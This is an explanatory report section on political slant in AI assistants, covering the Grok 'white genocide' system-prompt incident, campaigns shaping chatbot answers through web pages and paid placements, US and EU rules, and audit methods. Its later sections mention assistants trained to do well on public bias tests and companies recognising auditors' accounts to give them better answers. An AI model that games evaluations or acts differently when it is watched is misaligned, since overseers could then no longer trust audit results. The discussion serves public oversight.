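Telling participants that an assistant is neutral is also a weak substitute for letting them find it fair over months of use. Researchers could have people use the assistant for several weeks first, as Velez and colleagues did. Some participants could get balanced answers on subjects they know well before the assistant starts giving slanted answers on a subject they don't know well.

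Researchers would also need more than one measure of success. A balanced assistant doesn't argue for a side, so a shift in opinion can't show whether people believed it. Researchers could instead check whether users accepted facts that were awkward for their own party and could state the other side's case afterwards.

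## Who sets an assistant's political answers, and who can check them

A company that advertised a slanted assistant as neutral would be hard to catch, because outsiders see few of the decisions behind a political answer. The table lists the main points at which someone can change such an answer.

| Where | How it can change a political answer | What outsiders can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Determines which facts and phrases the model has met most often | Very little |
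| Raters' instructions | Tell people which answers to prefer | Usually nothing |
| Written principles | Guide the training and the tests | The full text, for OpenAI and Anthropic |
| System prompt | Gives the assistant standing instructions for every conversation | The text, if the company publishes it |
| Filters | Block or redirect some requests and answers | Refusals, but seldom the rules behind them |
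| Search results | Supply the pages the assistant reads before it answers | The links it cites, but not the pages it passed over |

Training data is especially hard to inspect. Hickok (2026) points out in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that OpenAI's published description of GPT-5 mentions only "diverse datasets" from the public internet, business partners, users and trainers. Raters' instructions mostly become public through leaks. In February 2025, for example, Business Insider reported from internal documents that xAI had told the people who train Grok to watch for "woke ideology". Companies often keep even system prompts secret. When xAI published Grok's in May 2025, it joined Anthropic as one of the few major companies to have done so, according to Techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*.

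An outsider who finds a slanted answer therefore can't easily tell where the slant came from. If an assistant began its answer to the San Diego voter with her electricity bill, it might have learned to do so from newspapers, raters might have preferred answers that did, or a search might have returned the power companies' campaign page. The cause matters because a company can rewrite a prompt in minutes but needs much longer to retrain a model.

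### Grok and "white genocide"

Early on 14 May 2025, Grok started telling users of Musk's social network X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. Velez and colleagues mention conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt that made it give a specific response on a political topic, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. An employee had made the change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, and it had skipped the usual code review (BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated*). xAI didn't name the employee. It promised to tighten its reviews, monitor Grok around the clock and publish Grok's system prompts, so that the public could comment on every change, as IT-Online reports.

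The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI gave the same explanation for an incident in February, when Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's explanation may be true both times, but nobody outside the company can confirm it. If it is true, a single employee was able to change Grok's political answers for everyone on X.

People noticed within hours because the instruction was clumsy. The subtler instruction in Velez and colleagues' experiment would have been much harder to spot, though it changed few minds.

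### How campaigns try to change the answers

People outside the company can also change an assistant's answers by changing what it finds on the web. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes how Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat running for Missouri's state legislature, found that chatbots had little information about him. One recommended his primary opponent, Tanya Lakins, because of her focus on small businesses. After Lloyd published a page of questions and answers about himself, the chatbot favoured him. This is weak evidence that the page worked, since assistants' answers vary. A chatbot that picked between the two at random would choose Lakins first and Lloyd second a quarter of the time.

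Lloyd was following advice from CampSight, a tool built by a progressive group. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines, who leads the CampSight team, says that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. Beth Simone Noveck, a professor at Northeastern University, told the New York Times that chatbots change too unpredictably for anyone to control them easily. Haines is more likely to be right about small races, where a search may find little besides the candidate's own website. New text can also reach voters quickly. Caucus AI, which tracks chatbots' answers about candidates, found that an addition to Wikipedia appeared in a chatbot's answer after about 12 minutes.

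Six months before the midterms, most of the Democratic and Republican strategists NOTUS interviewed had no method for influencing chatbots, but by October consultants were selling one. *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, describes a plan that the firm Visigent drew up for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. His campaign would publish hundreds of policy pages written for chatbots, pay for placements on websites that chatbots already cite, and keep changing the content until the chatbots' answers reflected his platform. There is no evidence that the campaign accepted the plan.

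Lloyd's page was ordinary campaigning, and it gave voters information they lacked. Paid placements are more worrying because voters may not learn who paid for them. Californian insurers created a similar problem in 1988 by sending money through groups that looked like consumer organizations.

A website that doesn't belong to a campaign can also have a lot of influence. Ben Torres Ezrick used AI agents to compile profiles of thousands of candidates for the Ballot Brief, a site he designed partly for chatbots to read. Duncan and Schaul (2026), in *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*, report that in the Washington Post's tests, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, objects to one man having so much influence.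 The citation counts show that assistants' answers aren't independent, so a voter who checks ChatGPT's answer against Copilot's may be reading the same website twice. The counts don't show that the site is slanted.

Such sites also spread mistakes. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the Post asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every American county. The more than 3,000 guides contained many errors, often because a chatbot had relied on a website that seemed to be partly AI-written. ChatGPT, for example, listed a Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist. OpenAI and Anthropic both had partnerships for reliable election information, but the ones that *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) describes cover voting procedures and results, so they would not have supplied a list of candidates.

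### The American rules on "woke" AI

The US government has tried to influence assistants through its purchasing. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be nonpartisan and not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

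The order binds agencies and, through their contracts, the companies that sell to them. It doesn't cover the versions of ChatGPT or Claude that voters use at home.

The December 2025 rules are in OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office. The memo repeats the definition of neutrality but leaves out "such as DEI". It requires surprisingly little measurement. Agencies must ask every seller for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. They may, but don't have to, ask for system prompts, details of filters, and the results of the seller's own bias tests, such as tests with paired political requests.

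The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Agencies have begun to apply it differently. The Pentagon issued contract templates on 20 October 2026 that keep the two principles, and compliance is mandatory according to the Pentagon's own memo (Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for many agencies, has moved further from the order. Companies including Microsoft and Nvidia had criticized parts of its draft contract clause (Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

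The final GSA clause took effect on 19 October, and formal rulemaking is due to follow (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*). The clause drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgments and instead requires sellers to make "reasonable efforts" to have their models respond accurately and objectively. But the government may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend the model's use at any time (Will, 2026, in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

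### Should a government define neutrality?

The administration argues that the government should hesitate to regulate private AI but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders in images. In the Stanford ratings, Americans of both parties saw a leftward slant in most companies' answers, so the concern isn't only Republican. A government also has good reason to want neutral tools. Someone who asks an agency's chatbot about her benefits can't switch to another agency, and any political opinion the chatbot offered would sound like the government's own.

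But a government that defines neutrality can also define its opponents' ideas as bias. The order's only example of a dogma is DEI, which Trump's party opposes. Its opening section counts the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI. If a federal employee asked a model whether lenders treat black mortgage applicants worse than similar white ones, truth-seeking would require the model to report the research, including any that found discrimination. A company worried about its contract might prefer a vaguer answer. A later president could replace "DEI" with "climate denial" in the same order, and companies would then have a reason to avoid answers that might sound like climate denial.

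The rules could also affect the assistants voters use, since training one model costs less than training two. Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) describes the administration as using its buying power to influence the values in AI systems. It is hard to tell how much companies have changed in response. Anthropic published its test of even-handedness four months after the order, while the White House's AI adviser was accusing the company of liberal bias. But it had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024 (Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*).

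Selective enforcement is another risk. Hickok's organization and others told the budget office that Grok violated the order, citing its "white genocide" claims and its doubts about the Holocaust's death toll. The administration kept expanding its use of Grok. Hickok is a party to that dispute, but the case shows that the effect of the rules depends heavily on who applies them.

Dropping "such as DEI" partly answers the charge of partisanship. The GSA clause is less reassuring because it removes most of the definition, which sellers could have used to dispute a decision, and leaves the government free to decide what counts as ideological. The risk would be smaller if agencies had to use a published test that protected both parties equally and was run by someone outside the administration.

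### The European rules

The European Union regulates AI companies directly, whoever their customers are, and doesn't define political neutrality. Simon describes two relevant laws. The AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce foreseeable harms, including harms to democratic processes. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the risks they pose to public debate and elections.

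Assistants don't fit neatly into the second law, because they find information as a search engine does but then write an answer. The AI Act also has stricter rules for systems intended to influence how people vote. A general assistant that answers a voter's question probably falls outside those rules, because its maker intends it for many uses, from recipes to homework. Simon wants regulators to close these gaps and treat assistants that can influence voting as "democratic-impact systems".

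The European approach has no official list of dogmas, but it leaves each company to judge first whether its own product threatens democracy. Authorities can also investigate for themselves, as the Dutch data protection regulator did when it tested chatbots' voting advice.

### Published principles and prompts

When a company publishes its principles, outsiders can check its assistant's answers against them. If ChatGPT told someone how to vote without being asked, a journalist could point to the rule it had broken. But outsiders can't tell from the principles whether the training worked, or whether raters followed the same rules.

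Publishing a system prompt would expose a crude instruction like the one in May 2025, as long as the published prompt was the one in use, but it wouldn't reveal a change made in training. Between releases, Grok stopped mirroring liberals but kept mirroring conservatives. This shift appeared in tests that didn't include the consumer app's prompt.

### Notice of changes

Under the GSA clause, a seller has seven days to tell the government about a material change that materially increases bias. This could lead a company to report a retrained model that did worse on its own tests, but the company wouldn't report a slant it hadn't noticed or didn't consider material. A change like Grok's could also be made and reversed before the notice was due. The notice goes only to the government, not to the public.

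A public log of every new model, prompt and search provider would be more useful, because the company wouldn't have to decide which changes were biased. Outsiders could then rerun their tests after each change. But even a complete log wouldn't include changes on the web. Werdmuller notes that Claude started linking to the Ballot Brief frequently between the Post's first and second rounds of tests. This could have happened without Anthropic changing anything.

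### Open test sets

An open test set lets anyone repeat a company's measurements and dispute the grading. It would show whether an assistant wrote a strong essay for one party and a weak one for the other. However, companies can train their models to do well on public questions, which is one of Hickok's objections to letting sellers test themselves. An outside group could keep some questions secret and compare results on the public and secret sets. If an assistant treated both sides equally on 96% of the public question pairs but only 80% of similar secret ones, its maker had probably trained it for the test.

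Even secret questions would cover only the subjects their writers had thought of. Nobody would have asked about baseball to find out whether Grok would bring up South Africa.

### Repeated outside audits

Repeated audits of the consumer apps are probably the most valuable check, because they test the training, prompts, filters and search results together. They can find a change even if the company doesn't know about it, but they can easily miss a short one. A weekly audit has a one-in-seven chance of running during a change that lasts a day.

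Small changes are also hard to detect, because answers vary so much. If an assistant went from favouring one party's arguments in 50% of its answers to 55%, an auditor would need about 1,600 answers from before the change and 1,600 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An audit from new accounts would also miss mirroring that depends on an assistant's memory of its user. A company that recognized the auditor's accounts could give them better answers than other users get.

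### Access to usage data

OpenAI's estimate that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show political bias comes from conversations that only OpenAI can see. Researchers with access to a random sample of these conversations could check the estimate and find out whether liberals and conservatives get different answers to similar questions. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms and search engines, so their access to an assistant's data depends partly on whether the assistant counts as one of these.

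Companies would have to remove personal details first, which is difficult when people discuss their politics alongside their health and jobs. Usage data also can't show what a user would have believed after a different answer. And it would be of little use for studying the small races where assistants may matter most. Only 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in late September asked for a voting recommendation, so a sample of a million would contain about 100 of them. Even if each came from a different congressional district, about 335 of the 435 districts would have none.
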